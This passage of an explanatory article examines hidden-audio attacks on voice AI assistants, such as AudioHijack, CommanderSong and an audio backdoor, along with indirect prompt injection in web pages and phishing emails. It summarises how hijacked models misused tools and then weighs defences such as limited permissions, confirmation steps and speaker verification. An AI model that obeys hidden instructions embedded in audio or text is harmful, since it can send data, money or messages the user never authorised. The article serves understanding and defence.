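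Stories of purchases are less certain. The headline of Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) suggests that the orders went through, but the article says only that the devices tried. The fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm any order by a viewer. Its staff tried two Alexa devices and could not get either to buy anything without a spoken confirmation, which Amazon said every purchase required. The broadcast is therefore good evidence that one voice can wake many devices, but not that it can make them buy anything.

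The presenter's remark was an accident, and everyone could hear it. Kingsley found no malicious use of hidden audio, and reports that the documented uses of inaudible sound on the public were for advertising. Researchers in one study identified 234 Android apps that listened for such signals. News searches turn up no confirmed attack either. This is only weak reassurance, because the victim of a hidden command might not notice anything to report.

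The OECD monitor's entry on AudioHijack records that researchers demonstrated an attack, but it names no victim, attacker or stolen data. Its AI-generated explanation describes the harm as "realized or highly plausible", without distinguishing between the two, and classifies the attack as an "incident" rather than a "hazard". "Hazard" is more accurate, because the attack has so far happened only in experiments. The page also states that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

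Criminals do hide instructions in text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that another company, Barracuda, analysed phishing emails that carried a lure for the reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant, but it does not say how common these emails were.

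Text is probably the easier choice for attackers for now. They can try the same sentence on every model without knowing its parameters, and copying the sentence doesn't damage it. Hidden audio may become more attractive if developers get better at filtering text, or if assistants start processing much more sound.

An attacker who altered a podcast would have to guess the right model, make changes that survive compression and reach an assistant with useful permissions. Researchers have tested parts of this. Kingsley describes CommanderSong, a 2018 attack that hid a command in a song. A speech recogniser picked up the command when the song was played from a YouTube video through a loudspeaker up to half a metre away. That suggests hidden sound can survive a video platform's compression, but the recogniser only transcribed the command. Chen and colleagues got models to misuse tools, but did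 not test a complete app or device. *SoundBreak* tested the effects of room acoustics only in simulation.

### The layers around the model

When IEEE Spectrum asked about AudioHijack, Microsoft noted that the researchers had tested the model directly. In its statement, which Futurism reprints, Microsoft added that developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection. Mistral did not reply.

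That is a fair point, but Microsoft did not claim that the attack would fail in a finished application. Its answer leaves protection to each developer, so how reassuring it is depends on which layers of protection developers add.

Limited permissions are the firmest protection, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model writes. An assistant doesn't need to send email while it summarises a recording. If the application withholds that tool, a hijacked model can write an email command, but no email will be sent. Developers also have to watch for less obvious routes, since a web search can carry private data to an outsider. Limited permissions don't prevent a false summary or an endless reply.

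Requiring confirmation before consequential actions gives the user back the chance to object, and Barracuda recommends it for payments and changes to suppliers' details. But a spoken "yes", like the one Alexa required, is weak confirmation because an attacker who can send one inaudible command can send an inaudible "yes" a few seconds later. A tap on the user's phone is safer. The application should enforce this step instead of relying on the model to ask for confirmation, which Voxtral-Mini sometimes did before sending email. It should also show the recipient or the amount, because people who see only "Continue?" may agree out of habit.

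Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to an authorised user. It would probably have stopped the San Diego presenter from waking other people's devices, but it is less useful against someone who can clone the owner's voice. It doesn't stop AudioHijack, because the real owner asks the question and the attack is in the recording they supply. With the Imperial College backdoor, the right voice triggers the attack. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) points out that the target could be a chief executive or a politician.

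Barracuda also advises developers to treat outside content as data and keep it separate from instructions. This is harder with sound than with email. Chen and colleagues note that in a voice chat, the user's question and the material to analyse can arrive in the same audio.

A visible transcript helps only if somebody reads it before the assistant acts. It would then expose the Imperial team's transfer requests and SWhisper's commands. It would help less against AudioHijack, where a separate recogniser would probably transcribe the ordinary speech, or against attacks that cause endless replies, where the text looks normal. Drivers can't safely read a transcript, and people who ask for a summary to save time probably won't. Keeping the audio as well would let someone investigate later, but the service would have to store the voices of everyone in the room.
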